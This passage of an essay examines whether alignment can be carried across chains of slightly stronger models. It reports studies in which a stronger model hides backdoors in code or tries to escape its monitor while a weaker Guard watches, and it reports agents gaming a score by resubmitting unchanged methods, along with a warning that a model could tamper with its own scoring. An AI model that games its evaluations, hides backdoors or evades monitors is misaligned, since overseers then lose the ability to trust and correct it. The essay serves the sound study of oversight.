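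In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

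Developers still catch some errors after they happen. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which it could do because the incidents were survivable.

Errors of skill are also easier to correct than errors of motive. A contributor to an online discussion of generalisation imagines a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong and the model can trace the error. If the model has instead learned to make people dependent on it, this causes no similar failure by the model's own standards, so it has no reason to remove that motive before training its successor.

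### Weak guards and strong escape artists

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role, using the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is $G$ and the Houdini's is $H$,

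$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

There were four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor.

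The researchers compared skill at each game with general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better but more capable Houdinis did not, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

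Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a chain. A trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard if oversight succeeds. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. This table applies their formula to a target model whose general ability is 1,000 points above the first Guard's, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role:

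| Advantage when both players have equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard ahead by 1,000 points | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Guard ahead by 500 points | 5% | 25% | 44% |
| Houdini ahead by 100 points | 0.2% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |

Short steps help a great deal when detecting deception is easier than deceiving an equally capable opponent. When deceiving is easier, each additional step adds another game that the Guard will probably lose.

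Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps. Their estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

These figures suggest that if a hop went wrong and produced a model that was trying to deceive the earlier one, the earlier model would often fail to catch it. They are not estimates of how often short hops would fail, because the researchers instructed every Houdini to work against its Guard, whereas Christiano hopes that most hops will produce a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

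People could measure most of these results because Mafia has rules for winning, the debate questions had known answers, and tests confirmed whether a backdoor worked. Wargames had no such standard, and another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The researchers also played only single steps and calculated the rest, so they didn't test whether a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely.

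### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Developers have begun to use models in this way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they could also help align them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

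The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on another test the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not generalise, so the variety of feedback mattered.

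The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it somewhat too high.

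A separate experiment was much closer to a short step. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

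This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising for that same audit score. Because the score served as training feedback, the 65% could overstate the improvement in behaviour that the audit doesn't measure. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

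They chose these faults because people could measure them, unlike problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Even with clear scores, the agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor caught these attempts, but the researchers warn that a model that pursued high scores more strongly could tamper with the scoring or deliberately select favourable results.

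### Research that no program can score

To help with the hardest parts of alignment, a model would have to decide which experiments matter and what their results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about how to control the characters that language models adopt. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question to write their own paper, and the original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

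The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, badly designed tests, and treated the failures as findings. One author called a conclusion "a huge leap" from the evidence.

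Other AI systems had pointed out many of the same faults in their reviews. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the main problem seems to have been poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

Both this study and the main study of the ten faults used Claude Opus 4.8. It did well when it could improve a score over many attempts and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The tasks differed in other ways too, and two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, although a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

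No program could score these papers, but people who had spent months on the same questions could judge them. A later model might produce alignment research that nobody could judge as well. If the model checking that research also had poor judgement, generalising in short steps could fail even if every model involved were honest.

### Making the unexplained step smaller

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, objects that many alignment proposals rely at some point on "magic" generalisation to unfamiliar cases. For example, developers might train one model to explain another's internal activity. They can train it only on questions whose answers they can verify, so they have to hope that it also answers the interesting questions correctly.

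Generalising in short steps has the same weakness. Version 1 learns to check other models on cases that people can mark, but eventually it has to check a case that they can't. Splitting the process into ten steps doesn't explain why version 1's honesty should carry over to that case.

Gao thinks a good proposal should avoid such a step, make a strong case that it relies on less unexplained generalisation than the alternatives, or test the generalisation and understand it deeply. Someone who replied agreed about testing but warned that anyone who dismissed all generalisation to new cases in advance would wrongly conclude that neural networks don't work at all.

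Short steps do well by Gao's standard if researchers can try them out in advance. They could build a chain of five models, with the last still well below the level at which people can no longer check answers. They would build the chain twice, starting once with a model made as honest as they could manage and once with a model trained to say whatever its judges would believe. Each model would help train the next, and people would mark the fifth model's answers to questions that none of the earlier models had seen marked.

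If the fifth model in the second chain still told its judges whatever they would believe, the short hops would have preserved the bad motive. If the fifth model in the first chain had also started to do this, the hops would have introduced that motive. Either result would help developers estimate how often a hop fails and how often the previous model detects the failure, the two figures assumed in the ten-hop calculation.
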